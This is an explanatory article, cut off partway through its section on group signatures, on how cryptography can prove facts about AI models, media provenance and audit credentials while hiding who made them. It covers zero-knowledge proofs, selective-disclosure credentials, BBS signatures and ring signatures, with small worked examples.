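# Proving facts about AI systems and outputs without revealing who made them

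## What is to be proved, what is to be hidden, and the basic tools

Several branches of cryptography let a person or an organisation prove that a statement is true while hiding their identity or the private information that makes it true. The theory dates from the 1980s, and some of it is now used in digital identity wallets and age checks. Generative AI has added new statements to prove, such as that a certain model wrote a text, that a camera took a picture, or that an AI system passed a legally required test. The people and companies able to prove such things often have reasons to stay anonymous or keep the details private.

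Suppose a newsroom receives a video of guards beating a prisoner. The source works in the prison, and the video must not be traceable to them. The editors want evidence that a camera recorded the scene and that no AI model generated it. They won't be able to tell by watching the footage closely if AI-generated media is "becoming indistinguishable from reality", in the words of a British government notice (Government Communications, *Content Credentials*, October 2026).

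Some cameras sign their files, which would help. But a signature that identifies the camera may well identify its owner, and if the editors remove it before publication, readers have no signature to check. Paquin's *Privacy for C2PA signers* lists this among the cases that current provenance technology handles badly. The newsroom wants to publish the video with its guarantees intact and without revealing even a device identifier.

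### Claims and secrets

The editors are asking about the method of generation, meaning whether a camera, a person with editing software or an AI model made the file. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body, has a standard for attaching signed records of origin to media files. C2PA requires every standard record to state whether the file is new, such as a photograph or the output of a generative model, or whether someone opened an existing file for editing.

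A claim of model identity names the AI model behind an output. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) observe in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* that it is not uncommon for an organisation to claim to run one program while outsiders suspect it of running another. A customer who pays for a developer's largest model sees only the text that comes back, and a cheaper model may produce much the same text. A claim of compliance states that a developer or its model meets a rule. For example, a developer may have to show a regulator that it left medical records out of the training data, or that a model refused enough dangerous requests in a prescribed test.

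The creator of a piece of content may need to hide their identity, as the prison source does. A developer may want to hide its name, for instance while an outside body compares unreleased models. It will nearly always want to hide its weights (the numbers, set in training, that make up the model), its training data and its prompts (the instructions it gives the model).

Protecting one of these secrets can expose another. The simplest way to prove model identity is to let an auditor run the same prompt through the same model, which gives the auditor the weights and the user's prompt, whose wording may reveal who the user is. If the developer instead signs every output with a company key, the weights stay private, but the signature identifies the developer.

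### Hashes, signatures and certificates

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string, its hash. Changing a single pixel of a photograph produces a completely different hash, and nobody can feasibly find two files with the same hash. A hash therefore works as a fingerprint that exposes any alteration.

A commitment also uses a hash, to fix a piece of data while keeping it hidden. The committing party hashes the data together with a long random number and publishes the result. Later it can reveal both, and anyone can recompute the hash to confirm that neither has changed. Without the random number, someone could work out a hidden date of birth by hashing every date in a century, since there are only about 36,500 and a computer can hash them all in a moment. A developer can commit to a model's weights in the same way, after which it cannot pass off a different model as the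 one it committed to.

A digital signature ties a file to a key. The signer holds a private key and gives out a matching public key. Only the private key can produce the signature, and anyone with the public key can check it. The check shows that the owner of the key signed exactly this file, but not who the owner is. A certificate identifies the owner with a short signed statement that the public key belongs to a given person, company or device. A certificate authority is an organisation that signs certificates and that everyone else has agreed to trust.

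Camera makers now have this role. The image sensor in the iPhone 18 Pro, announced in September 2026, generates its own key pair on the factory line and never releases the private key, and Apple certifies the public key (Gregory, 2026, *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*). C2PA's records also depend on trusted signers. Its *Content Credentials* specification uses signatures to expose tampering and a separate trust model to decide whose signatures count.

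Facts about people can be shared the same way. Bernstein, Burnett and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Credentials Overview v1.0*, a guide to the web's standards for digital credentials, describe three roles. The issuer vouches for some facts and signs them as a credential, the holder keeps the credential and shows it, and the verifier checks it. In their example, a university issues a degree, a graduate holds it and an employer verifies it. Some credential formats also let the holder show a few of the facts without revealing the rest.

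In the prison case, the camera maker is the issuer and the source is the holder. The verifiers are the newsroom and every reader who checks the published file, including the prison's management. The source can be anonymous to some of these parties and not to others. Anonymity from the camera maker is harder to achieve because, as Paquin points out, a certificate authority can always recognise a certificate that it issued.

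### Zero-knowledge proofs

A proof usually reveals more than the truth of its conclusion. For example, the easiest way to prove that a map has a route that visits every town exactly once is to draw the route, which also reveals it. In *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems*, Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1989) asked how much knowledge a proof must convey, and defined zero-knowledge proofs as those that convey nothing beyond the correctness of the statement.

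Such a proof needs three properties. Completeness means that an honest prover with a true statement convinces the verifier. Soundness means that a dishonest prover with a false statement fails, except with a probability small enough to ignore. Zero knowledge means that the verifier learns nothing except that the statement is true. Goldwasser and colleagues defined this to mean that the verifier could have computed everything it sees during the proof without the prover, given only that the statement is true.

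Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, in *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity*, then showed that, if secure encryption exists, every statement in the class NP has a zero-knowledge proof. NP contains the statements for which a computer can quickly check a supplied solution. This covers many statements, including that some hidden photograph becomes a given one when cropped, or that some hidden weights turn a given prompt into a given answer. The theorem does not establish how much computation the proof takes, which is the main difficulty for AI models.

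Schnorr's protocol lets someone prove they own a private key without showing it. The statement they prove is "I know the secret number behind this public number". The version here follows *On Σ-protocols* (Damgård, 2010), with numbers small enough to work through by hand.

All multiplication is modulo 23, meaning only the remainder after division by 23 counts. The powers of 2 then repeat in a cycle of 11 (2, 4, 8, 16, 9, 18, 13, 3, 6, 12, 1), so exponents matter only modulo 11. The prover picks a secret x = 7 and publishes y = 13, the remainder of 2⁷ = 128.

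1. The prover picks a random number r = 5, the nonce, and sends t = 2⁵ = 32, which leaves 9.
2. The verifier replies with a random challenge, c = 3.
3. The prover sends the response s = r + c·x = 5 + 21 = 26, which leaves 4 modulo 11.

The verifier now checks that 2ˢ equals t·yᶜ modulo 23. The left side is 2⁴ = 16. On the right, 13³ = 2197, which leaves a remainder of 12 when divided by 23, and 9 × 12 = 108, which leaves 16. The two sides agree because 2 to the power r + c·x equals 2ʳ · (2ˣ)ᶜ, which is t·yᶜ.

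An impostor who does not know x could still pass by luck. Damgård shows that anyone holding correct answers to two different challenges for the same t can calculate x from them. An impostor who cannot find x can therefore prepare for at most one challenge and has to hope that the verifier picks it. The chance of that is one in eleven in the toy version. The example challenge in Hao's *Schnorr Non-interactive Zero-Knowledge Proof* (2017) is 160 bits long, which lowers the chance to one in 2¹⁶⁰.

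The response reveals nothing about the secret x, because the nonce r masks it. Taken alone, s = 4 is consistent with any x: if x were 1 then r would be 1, and if x were 2 then r would be 9. The verifier has also seen t, so the argument has to cover the whole exchange. Someone who has never known x can choose c = 3 and s = 4 first, then calculate the t that makes the check succeed, which is 9. This produces exactly the exchange above. Since anybody can produce such a record without knowing x, the record cannot contain information about x. It convinces the verifier only because the verifier received t before choosing c.

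With numbers this small, an eavesdropper could try successive powers of 2 until they found 13. In practice, according to Hao, the modulus is typically 2,048 to 3,072 bits long and the exponents 224 to 256 bits, which is far too large for such a search.

The prover must use a fresh nonce each time. Suppose the prover uses r = 5 again and the second challenge is 4. The response is 5 + 28 = 33, which is 0 modulo 11. An observer then has two equations, r + 3x = 4 and r + 4x = 0. Subtracting the first from the second gives the secret, x = −4, which is 7 modulo 11. Hao notes that the attack also works on two different nonces if the observer knows the gap between them. In the draft internet specification *Interactive Sigma Proofs*, Orrù and Yun (2026) warn that leaking even a few bits at this step could be enough to recover the whole secret.

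A newsroom cannot hold a live exchange with each of its readers, and the argument that a live exchange leaks nothing relies on the verifier picking challenges at random, as the rules require. A standard technique, the Fiat–Shamir transformation, deals with both problems. The prover computes the challenge by hashing t together with y and any relevant context. Nobody can steer the output of a good hash function, so it can replace an honest verifier, and anyone can check the finished proof later. If the context includes the video, the proof becomes a digital signature on the video. Orrù and Yun caution that a quantum computer could solve the underlying problem and forge such proofs, although the proofs would still leak nothing extra.

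### Hiding a fact, hiding a name, preventing a link

Schnorr's protocol hides x but does little to protect the prison source's identity, because every proof reveals the public key y. Suppose the source sends a second video a month later, filmed from a kitchen window and signed with the same key. Everyone can see that the two files share an owner, and the view from the window identifies that owner even though the certificate carries no name.

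Hiding a fact, hiding a name and preventing a link are separate tasks. A developer hides a fact by keeping its model's weights secret, and a source hides its name by leaving it off the certificate. Preventing a link requires that two proofs from the same source look no more related than proofs from two different sources, a property called unlinkability. A source could request a new certificate for every file so that readers had no repeated certificate to match, but Paquin observes that the issuer could still trace each one. Unlinkability towards verifiers is therefore weaker than issuer unlinkability, which holds even against the party that signed the credential.

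People who work on digital identity cards worry about the same gap. In *Preventing Abuse of Digital Credentials*, Appelquist and Thomson (2025) warn that when a holder uses some common formats for showing selected facts, the presentation can always be traced with the issuer's help, however few facts it includes. They think zero-knowledge proofs might prevent this but would also make it easier for people to share credentials.

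Apple's feature hides the name differently. Its servers check the sensor's signature and then sign the finished picture with the same Apple signature they put on every such image. A reader learns that some iPhone with this feature took the picture. This hides the photographer in an anonymity set, the cryptographers' term for all the parties who could have produced the proof as far as the verifier can tell. A smaller set gives less protection, so the photographer gets very little if only two people in the prison own the new phone.

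### A proof covers only its own statement

Suppose the newsroom's video arrives with a valid signature and a proof that hides the source completely. The editors have learned only that a key certified by a camera maker signed the file. Someone could have pointed the camera at a screen showing an AI-generated scene. Gregory found no indication in Apple's technical paper of whether its fraud checks test for this. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* tests for a real three-dimensional subject, but as of December 2026 it covers only still images, not video.

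Even if a real camera recorded a real scene, the editors still have to check where and when it was filmed, since the beating may have happened in another prison or another year. The *Newsroom Guide for Authentication and Verification in the AI Age* (2026), from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), distinguishes authentication, which is checking where a file came from, from verification, which is checking whether it shows what people claim it shows, and a file can pass one without passing the other.

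This point applies to every tool in this section. The World Wide Web Consortium's standard *Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0* (2024) warns that a credential can pass every check and still contain false claims. Allen and colleagues make the same observation about programs that fetch data from the web. Cryptography can establish that a weather report came from a particular site, but not that the report is accurate.

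With AI systems, the gap between what is proved and what people want to know is easier to miss because the two sound so similar. A proof that the model behind a certain commitment wrote a text does not show that the developer sells that model under a famous name, unless the statement includes that too. Similarly, a developer can prove that its model scored 95% on a safety test, but whoever wrote the rule must judge whether the test measures safety.

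## Credentials that show some facts and hide the rest

An auditor tests an AI model and signs a credential with five fields: the developer's name, the model's name, the audit date, the result, and a training-compute band, which gives the rough amount of computation used to train the model. The developer holds the credential. A hospital comparing models without knowing who made them wants proof that each one passed a recent audit, so the developer wants to show the result and the date and hide the other three fields.

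An ordinary signature covers the whole file, so deleting any field invalidates it. The auditor can instead sign a hash of each field, which lets the developer reveal the fields one at a time. Alternatively, the developer can keep the signed credential private and send a zero-knowledge proof about it.

### Salted hashes

SD-JWT, a credential format that the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published as a proposed standard in November 2025, relies on signing hashes. Under the rules in *Selective Disclosure for JSON Web Tokens* (Fett, Yasuda and Campbell, 2025), the auditor would issue the credential in three steps.

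1. For each field, the auditor generates a salt, which is a string of 128 random bits, and joins it to the field's name and value. The standard calls the combined string a disclosure.
2. The auditor hashes each disclosure, shuffles the five hashes and puts them in a file with its own name, an expiry date and a public key belonging to the developer.
3. The auditor signs the file and sends it to the developer together with the five disclosures.

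To show the result and the date, the developer sends the hospital the signed file and those two disclosures. The hospital checks the auditor's signature, hashes the two disclosures and confirms that both hashes are in the file. It learns nothing from the other three hashes in the file.

Without salts, the hospital could guess the hidden fields by hashing each possible training-compute band, or every name on a list of AI companies, and looking for the results in the file. With a salt, it would have to try 2¹²⁸ possible salts for every guess. Each field needs its own salt because showing a field also reveals its salt. If the fields shared one, the hospital could use it to guess the rest.

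The international standard for mobile driving licences, ISO 18013-5, uses the same method. *Anonymous Credentials from ECDSA* (Frigo and shelat, 2024) describes the standard's credential, the mdoc, as a signed list of numbered hashes, each covering a random value, a field's name and the field's value. An mdoc can contain the field "age_over_18" with the value "true", so a driver can prove they are an adult without giving a date of birth. Our auditor could likewise add a field stating that training compute was below some threshold. But it would have to choose the threshold before signing, because the holder can only show fields exactly as the issuer signed them.

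The hospital also needs to know that the credential belongs to whoever is showing it, because anyone who has received the file could present it as their own. So the hospital sends the developer a fresh random number. The developer signs this number, the hospital's identity and a hash of what it is showing, using the private key that matches the public key in the file. Fett and colleagues call this key binding. It is optional, and they warn verifiers to decide in advance whether to require it, since an attacker could leave the extra signature out.

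The credential still reveals some information. The hospital can count the hashes, so if the auditor adds a sixth field only for models with a past safety incident, a sixth hash reveals the incident. Fett and colleagues recommend adding decoy hashes of random numbers in such cases. The hospital can also see the auditor's name, which identifies the client if the auditor has only one.

### Repeated signatures and one-use batches

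After the hospital's comparison, the developer shows the same credential to an insurer and this time reveals its name. The hospital and the insurer now hold files with the same signature, five hashes and public key. If they compare files, or if hackers publish both, the hospital's anonymous bidder can be identified. Fett and colleagues point out that files can be linked this way even if the holder reveals no fields, which people who choose to hide their data probably don't expect.

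To prevent this, the auditor usually issues a batch of credentials with the same five values. Each has new salts and a new public key, and the developer uses it only once. The auditor must also round or randomise the issue and expiry times, because timestamps accurate to the second would link the batch. An auditor with twenty clients could do this easily. For identity cards, Frigo and shelat expect issuers to need thousands of mdocs per person, and every phone has to keep track of which ones it has used.

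Issuing credentials in batches stops verifiers from matching their records with each other, but the issuer can still trace each credential if a verifier forwards it, just as it can when every file gets a new certificate. According to Fett and colleagues, no credential based on salted hashes, including mdocs, can prevent this, because the verifier receives the issuer's actual signature.

An issuer learns nothing if the verifier keeps the file to itself and never contacts the issuer, for instance to ask whether the credential is still valid. But Fett and colleagues give the example of a government that issues credentials and orders verifiers to report the ones they see. An AI developer would face the same risk if the auditor were a state regulator.

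### BBS signatures

David Chaum described a stronger kind of credential in 1985. According to Frigo and shelat, a user of his system could prove that they held a suitable credential, and even the issuer and verifier working together could not link the proof to that user. The early schemes limited how people could use their credentials. In 2001 Jan Camenisch and Anna Lysyanskaya published one without those limits, which let a holder show a credential many times without anyone being able to link the showings. They also identified that such schemes needed a signature whose owner could efficiently prove that they had it. The owner could then send a proof, different each time, instead of the signature.

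Camenisch and Lysyanskaya's 2001 scheme took several hundred slow calculations each time someone showed a credential. BBS signatures are much faster. They are named after Dan Boneh, Xavier Boyen and Hovav Shacham, who introduced the scheme in 2004 as part of a method for signing on behalf of a group. Camenisch and Lysyanskaya turned it into a stand-alone signature for credentials the same year. *The BBS Signature Scheme*, a specification by Looker, Kalos and colleagues (2025), uses a shorter version that Tessaro and Zhu published in 2023.

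The calculations use points on an elliptic curve. Anyone can add two points, or multiply a point by a whole number through repeated addition, but nobody can feasibly work back from the point xP to the number x. This does the same job as the powers of 2 in Schnorr's protocol. The auditor has a secret number x and a public key W = xP₂, where P₂ is a fixed public point. There are also fixed public points P₁ and H₁ to H₅, one H for each field. The auditor turns the five fields into numbers m₁ to m₅, chooses another number e, and calculates:

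B = P₁ + m₁H₁ + m₂H₂ + m₃H₃ + m₄H₄ + m₅H₅

A = B / (x + e)

Dividing by a number here means multiplying by its inverse, modulo the number of points in the group. The signature is the pair (A, e), which takes up 80 bytes however many fields there are. (The full scheme adds another term to B for information that the holder must always show.)

Checking the signature requires a pairing, a function h that combines two points so that h(aP, bQ) = h(P, Q)ᵃᵇ. It lets a verifier check a multiplication without knowing the numbers involved. Someone who has all five fields can calculate B and check that:

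h(A, W + eP₂) = h(B, P₂)

The point W + eP₂ is (x + e)P₂, and A is B divided by x + e, so the factors of x + e cancel and both sides are equal. Only someone who knows x can produce a suitable A.

If the developer sent A and e to the hospital, every showing would again contain the same signature. It therefore chooses two new random numbers, r₁ and r₂, each time and sends three disguised points:

D = r₂B

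A′ = r₁r₂A

B′ = r₁D − eA′

The hospital checks that h(A′, W) = h(B′, P₂), which holds only if B′ is x times A′. A real signature passes because (x + e)A = B, so xA = B − eA, and multiplying both sides by r₁r₂ gives xA′ = B′.

In this small example, each point is a plain number modulo 101, which removes all security but keeps the arithmetic. Let x = 7, e = 3 and B = 50, so that A = 50/10 = 5. With r₁ = 2 and r₂ = 3, the developer gets D = 150, which is 49 modulo 101, then A′ = 30 and B′ = 98 − 90 = 8. The check works because 7 × 30 = 210, which is 8 modulo 101. At the next showing, with r₁ = 4 and r₂ = 5, the developer gets D = 48, A′ = 100 and B′ = 94, and the check works again because 7 × 100 is 94 modulo 101. The two sets of numbers come from the same signature but have nothing visible in common.

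So far, the hospital knows that the auditor signed something. The developer must also prove that the signed fields include the date and result it is showing, which are m₃ and m₄. It does this with a Schnorr-type proof that it knows e, r₁, r₂ and the three hidden fields, and that these numbers satisfy two equations:

B′ = r₁D − eA′

P₁ + m₃H₃ + m₄H₄ = D/r₂ − m₁H₁ − m₂H₂ − m₅H₅

The hospital can calculate the left side of the second equation from the fields it has seen. On the right side, each hidden number gets its own random mask, as x did in Schnorr's protocol. The challenge depends on a fresh random number from the hospital, so nobody can reuse the proof elsewhere.

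The auditor can't recognise the developer either, even with x and a full list of the signatures it has issued. For any credential it has signed with the same date and result, some choice of r₁ and r₂ would have produced the same D, A′ and B′. The anonymity set is therefore every holder whose credential matches the fields shown. If the auditor finished only one audit on 14 October, showing that date identifies the developer. The developer can instead hide the date and add a zero-knowledge proof that it falls within the past year.

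The proof is small, at 368 bytes for the auditor's credential. It consists of three 48-byte points, four 32-byte numbers and 32 bytes for each hidden field. Frigo and shelat timed BBS on a credential with 100 fields, three of them shown. A desktop processor took 10.2 milliseconds to make the proof and 8 milliseconds to check it.

### Standards and phone hardware

The BBS specification is still a draft. *The BBS Signature Scheme* (IRTF, 2026) reached its tenth revision in January 2026 and had not been published in final form by June. The Internet Research Task Force (IRTF), the IETF's research counterpart, plans to publish it as an informational document, not a formal standard. In a related draft, Bormann (2026) proposed a credential format built on BBS in June. Another, Kalos and Bernstein's *Blind BBS Signatures* (2026), specifies a way for an issuer to sign fields it cannot see. In Europe,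 a scheme must also be on the EU cybersecurity agency's list of approved methods before regulated identity systems can use it, as Lehmann (2026) explains in *EUDI Wallet & Anonymous Credentials*, a talk on the EU's digital identity wallet.

A bigger obstacle is that the security chips in today's phones don't support BBS. A credential is data, so a developer that passed an audit could give copies to ten others. Copies of an ordinary credential can be recognized by their identical signatures, but with unlinkable proofs nobody could spot them. Frigo and shelat consider this the most serious obstacle to anonymous credentials. Issuers of identity documents deal with it by tying each credential to a private key inside a phone's secure element, a chip that will sign with the key but never release it. The secure elements in today's phones can make signatures with ECDSA, the most widely used signature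 scheme based on elliptic curves, on a standard curve called P-256, but they can't do calculations on the curves that BBS needs for its pairings.

*Device Binding for Anonymous Credentials on Legacy Phones* (Lehmann and Zacharakis, 2026) keeps the chip's public key as a hidden field in the BBS credential. The hospital sends a fresh random number, the chip signs it with ordinary ECDSA, and the phone proves in zero knowledge that the signature is valid under the hidden key. If the phone sent the signature itself, the hospital would need the chip's public key to check it, and that key would link every showing.

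The main difficulty is that arithmetic on P-256 doesn't fit the number system of the BBS curve. Lehmann and Zacharakis solve this by moving the commitment to the hidden key onto a third curve, whose number system matches P-256. Their most compact proof is 1.46 kilobytes and takes 344 milliseconds to produce and 54 to check. A version with simpler cryptography, using only Schnorr-type proofs, takes a similar time to produce but is 172 kilobytes. Celi, Lehmann and colleagues (2026) propose this simpler version for standardisation in *Schnorr-Type Proofs of Possession for ECDSA Device Binding*. They say the lack of such a method was a key reason the EU's wallet started with batches of single-use credentials.

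An AI developer could use BBS more easily than someone with a phone, because it can keep its key in a secure module on a server, and Lehmann notes that server hardware is far easier to change. *Device-Bound Anonymous Credentials With(out) Trusted Hardware* (Friedrichs, Harding and colleagues, 2025) includes a version for a remote secure element that still protects the holder's privacy. The auditor's credential could therefore use BBS without waiting for new phones, though a credential for a photographer or a source in a prison could not.

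### Proofs over ordinary ECDSA signatures

BBS also requires every issuer to adopt a new kind of signature. Frigo and shelat, both at Google, found in informal interviews that government issuers seemed unwilling or unable to do so. Many of these issuers sign inside hardware modules that support only ECDSA and an older scheme, RSA. Frigo and shelat's method leaves the issuer's signature unchanged and proves facts about it. Google has released the method as open-source software called Longfellow. *SoK* (Bormann and Lehmann, 2026), a survey of credentials for identity wallets, treats this approach and BBS-type signatures as the two basic ways to build an anonymous credential.

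With Longfellow, the auditor signs an ordinary mdoc and needn't know that the developer will ever make a zero-knowledge proof about it. The developer keeps the mdoc, and so its signature, hashes and public key, to itself. It sends the hospital a proof that it holds a document meeting four conditions:

- the auditor's ECDSA signature on the document is valid;
- the document contains the hashes of the result and the date being shown;
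- today falls between the document's start and expiry dates;
- the private key that matches the public key in the document has just signed the record of this session with the hospital.

Normal software on the developer's machine, or on a holder's phone, generates the proof. The secure element only has to make the ECDSA signature it would have made anyway.

To make the proof, the software first writes the checks as a circuit, a long series of additions and multiplications. It then uses sumcheck, a technique from the early 1990s that lets a verifier confirm a long sum without adding it up. For example, the expression f(a, b) = 1 + 2a + 3ab has the values 1, 1, 3 and 6 when a and b are each 0 or 1, and a prover could use sumcheck to show that they add up to 11.

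1. The prover adds up over b and sends the result, 7a + 2. The verifier tries a = 0 and a = 1, gets 2 and 9, and confirms that they add up to 11. It then picks a random value, a = 5, for which 7a + 2 is 37.
2. The prover sends f(5, b) = 11 + 15b. The verifier tries b = 0 and b = 1, gets 11 and 26, and confirms that they add up to 37. It picks b = 4, for which 11 + 15b is 71.
3. The verifier works out f(5, 4) for itself and gets 71.

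A prover who claimed a total of 12 would have to send a false expression in step 1. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so a random value of a from a very large range would almost certainly expose the lie. The verifier saves more work as the sum grows. With 20 variables, the sum has over a million values, but the verifier needs only 20 rounds and one calculation of f.

Sumcheck alone isn't zero-knowledge, because the prover's expressions depend on the secret document. Frigo and shelat's prover therefore sends only commitments to these expressions. It then uses Ligero, a proof system built from hash functions, to show in zero knowledge that the committed expressions would have passed the verifier's checks. Ligero could handle the whole circuit directly, but it would be about 20 times slower at proving facts about SHA-256, the hash function mdocs use.

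ECDSA works with very large numbers and SHA-256 with individual bits, so each is much faster to prove in its own number system. The prover therefore makes a separate proof for each and adds a check that both used the same document. Without that check, a dishonest prover could supply a properly signed document to one proof and a forged one to the other.

Longfellow runs on an ordinary phone. On a Pixel 6 Pro, released in 2021, Frigo and shelat's implementation took 1.17 seconds to prove that the holder of an mdoc was over 18, and 0.68 seconds to check the proof. Hashing the document, which can be up to 2,231 bytes long, took most of the time. With a simplified 183-byte credential, the phone needed 0.47 seconds and the proof was 291 kilobytes. Earlier systems built on standard signatures needed around one to two and a half minutes. Unlike Longfellow, they also needed a trusted setup, a one-off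 ceremony to create parameters that every issuer and verifier has to trust. Software improvements have continued, and in 2026 Lehmann and Zacharakis put Longfellow at about half a second and 300 kilobytes.

Microsoft's Crescent, a rival system, does most of its computation once per credential. eid-privacy (2025), a website that compares these systems, reports that this preparation takes 140 seconds and 1.1 gigabytes on a workstation for a mobile driving licence. A developer might accept that for a credential that lasts a year, but the preparation would be hard to run on a phone.

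Lehmann and Zacharakis object to proofs over whole ECDSA credentials for several reasons. Three hundred kilobytes is too much to send when someone taps a phone on a reader. Every new feature requires redesigning and recertifying a large circuit, and subtle mistakes in circuits have repeatedly caused serious security holes in other systems. Work on common standards for such proofs has gone on for more than eight years without agreement. Lehmann and Zacharakis are developing a competing approach, but their concern about mistakes is hard to dismiss, since a faulty circuit might accept a forged audit and nobody could inspect the document behind it. Speed and size matter less for the auditor's credential, which a developer might show a few times a month over the internet.

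Longfellow's method could also hide which auditor signed. Frigo and shelat suggest proving that the issuer's key is on an approved list without revealing which one. This would help a developer whose auditor has few other clients. It resembles the group signatures covered in the next section.

### Quantum computers, and how the methods compare

A large quantum computer could forge an auditor's ECDSA or BBS signature, just as it could forge Schnorr proofs. The hidden fields in SD-JWT and mdoc credentials would stay hidden, because the salted hashes don't depend on elliptic curves. Issuers could switch these credentials to a quantum-resistant signature and keep the rest of the format. They would have to replace BBS altogether, although Looker and colleagues note that old proofs would still reveal nothing about the hidden fields. That lasting secrecy matters to a developer who wants to stay anonymous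 for decades.

Longfellow's proof system is safe against quantum computers because it relies only on hash functions, but Longfellow as a whole is not, though eid-privacy's *Longfellow* page lists it as safe. The proof is about an ECDSA signature, and someone who forged that signature with a quantum computer could make a valid proof about the forgery. To prevent this, issuers and phone chips would first have to move to quantum-safe signatures, and Longfellow would need new circuits to verify them.

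The table compares the methods, assuming that the fields shown don't themselves identify the holder.

| Method | Can verifiers link two showings? | Can the issuer link them with a verifier's help? | Works with today's phone chips? | Cost per showing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD-JWT or mdoc, reused | Yes | Yes | Yes | A few hashes and signature checks |
| SD-JWT or mdoc, one-use batch | No | Yes | Yes | The same, but the issuer may have to sign thousands of credentials per holder |
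| BBS, not tied to a device | No | No | Needs no special chip, but holders can share copies | About 10 ms; under 1 kB |
| BBS with a hidden ECDSA device key | No | No | Yes | About 350 ms to prove; 1.5 kB or 172 kB, depending on the version |
| Longfellow, over an ordinary mdoc | No | No | Yes | About 0.5 to 1.2 seconds to prove on a phone; about 300 kB |

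## Signing as an unnamed member of a group

Frigo and shelat proposed hiding an auditor's name by proving that its key is on an approved list without revealing which key it is. Suppose the list contains two firms, with public keys 13 and 6 in the toy version of Schnorr's protocol (powers of 2, modulo 23). The hospital should learn only that one of the two firms signed.

### Either-or proofs

The firm with key 13 knows the secret for that key, 7, but not the secret for key 6. It has to prove that it knows one or the other. Anyone can fake a Schnorr exchange if they choose the challenge first, so the firm can fake the exchange for key 6. The hospital picks the total that the two challenges must add up to, which stops the firm from faking both exchanges.

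1. For key 6, the firm picks the challenge c₂ = 4 and the response s₂ = 2, then works backwards to the t₂ that makes the check succeed. Since 6⁴ leaves 8, it needs t₂ × 8 to leave 2² = 4, which gives t₂ = 12.
2. For key 13, it picks the nonce 5 and calculates t₁ = 2⁵, which leaves 9.
3. It sends t₁ and t₂, and the hospital replies with a random total, 7.
4. The firm must now use c₁ = 7 − 4 = 3. It calculates s₁ = 5 + 3 × 7 = 26, which leaves 4 modulo 11, and sends both challenges and both responses.

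The hospital confirms that 3 + 4 = 7 and checks one equation per key:

Key 13: 2⁴ = 16, and 9 × 13³ leaves 9 × 12 = 108, which leaves 16.

Key 6: 2² = 4, and 12 × 6⁴ leaves 12 × 8 = 96, which leaves 4.

Suppose the other firm had signed instead, using its secret, 9. It would have faked the half for key 13, and could have picked c₁ = 3 and s₁ = 4, giving t₁ = 9. For its own key it could have picked the nonce 10, giving t₂ = 12, since 2¹⁰ leaves 12 when divided by 23. Because the total was 7, c₂ would have been 4, and s₂ would have been 10 + 4 × 9 = 46, which leaves 2 when divided by 11. Every number the hospital sees is the same as before. Each firm makes three random choices from eleven values, and exactly one combination produces this exchange, so for a total of 7 the chance is one in 1,331 whichever firm signs. The hospital therefore couldn't tell which firm signed, even with unlimited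 computing power or a copy of both secrets.

An impostor who knows neither secret has to fix both challenges in advance, and their sum matches the hospital's total only one time in eleven. With full-sized numbers the chance is negligible. *Proofs of Partial Knowledge and Simplified Design of Witness Hiding Protocols* (Cramer, Damgård and Schoenmakers, 1994) gave the general method. It works for any number of keys, with the work growing in proportion to that number. The keys can be of different kinds, so a signer can prove knowledge of either a Schnorr secret or an RSA one. The method also lets several people prove that they hold, say, three of ten secrets without revealing which three. If the signer computes the total by hashing t₁, t₂, the keys and a message, the proof becomes a signature on that message.

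### Ring signatures

The two firms did not have to cooperate, or even know about each other. Rivest, Shamir and Tauman called a signature with this property a ring signature in *How to Leak a Secret* (2001). Their example is a cabinet member who wants to leak a story about the prime minister. An ordinary signature would expose the source, and an unsigned message could have come from anyone. The source signs with their own secret key and the public keys of every other member, and the journalist learns that the story came from the cabinet.

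Their construction uses RSA keys. An RSA public key defines a scrambling function that anyone can run forwards but only the key's owner can run backwards. The signer picks a random input for each colleague and runs that colleague's function forwards. The signer then feeds the outputs into a chain of encryptions, keyed by a hash of the message, that must end on the value it started from. Only one output in the signer's own place will make the chain end on that value, and the signer runs their own function backwards to find an input that produces it. The signature contains one input per member and doesn't show which one the signer worked out last.

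Nobody manages the ring, so the signer doesn't have to trust anyone to keep their name secret. The verifier does have to trust that the listed keys belong to the people named. The other members needn't consent, which helps a whistleblower but can harm the rest of the ring. If eight AI developers had published signing keys, an employee with access to one key could issue a damaging statement that cast suspicion on all eight.

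Rivest and colleagues note that the signature grows with the ring because it lists the members. With 2,048-bit RSA keys, a signature for a cabinet of twenty would take about 11 kilobytes, roughly half of it for the list. An either-or signature with 256-bit exponents takes 64 bytes per member for a challenge and a response, plus the list. If the verifier can get the list elsewhere, the signature can be far shorter. *Elementary-Vector Modeling for Shorter VOLE-Based Signatures from SD and PKP* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a 3,673-byte ring signature, designed to resist quantum computers, for a ring of 2²⁰ (about a million) members.

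A ring of two can also be useful. Rivest and colleagues suggest that a company sign a draft contract with a ring containing only itself and the recipient. The recipient knows it didn't sign the draft, so the company must have. But the recipient can't convince a court of this, because it could have produced the signature itself. *HDKEM* (Shakib, Hafeez and Munir, 2026) uses rings of two to let computers identify each other without leaving evidence of the conversation, and one quantum-resistant signature of this kind adds 1,288 bytes. A prison source with a published key could use such a ring to reassure an editor, though the signature would prove nothing to readers.

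A ring signature hides the signer only among the ring's members. *Central Bank Digital Currencies* (2026) notes that transactions in Monero, a cryptocurrency that hides payers in rings, are not completely anonymous because the ring is visible. One malicious member could also sign a false story in the name of the entire group. Threshold ring signatures instead require a set number of members to sign together, while hiding which ones did. *LoTRS* (Jagganath, Esgin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a quantum-resistant version.

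### Group signatures

In a group signature, an issuer admits the members and a manager can reveal who signed. David Chaum and Eugène van Heyst introduced the idea in 1991. BBS credentials descend from the version in *Short Group Signatures* (Boneh, Boyen and Shacham, 2004). The issuer has a secret number x and gives each member a number e and the point A = P₁/(x + e), which is the BBS signature from the previous section with the fields left out. To sign a message, a member proves in zero knowledge that they hold such a pair and includes A in encrypted form.

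The encryption works as follows. The manager publishes three points U, V and H and keeps two numbers k₁ and k₂, for which k₁U = k₂V = H. The member picks random numbers a and b and sends:

T₁ = aU

T₂ = bV

T₃ = A + (a + b)H

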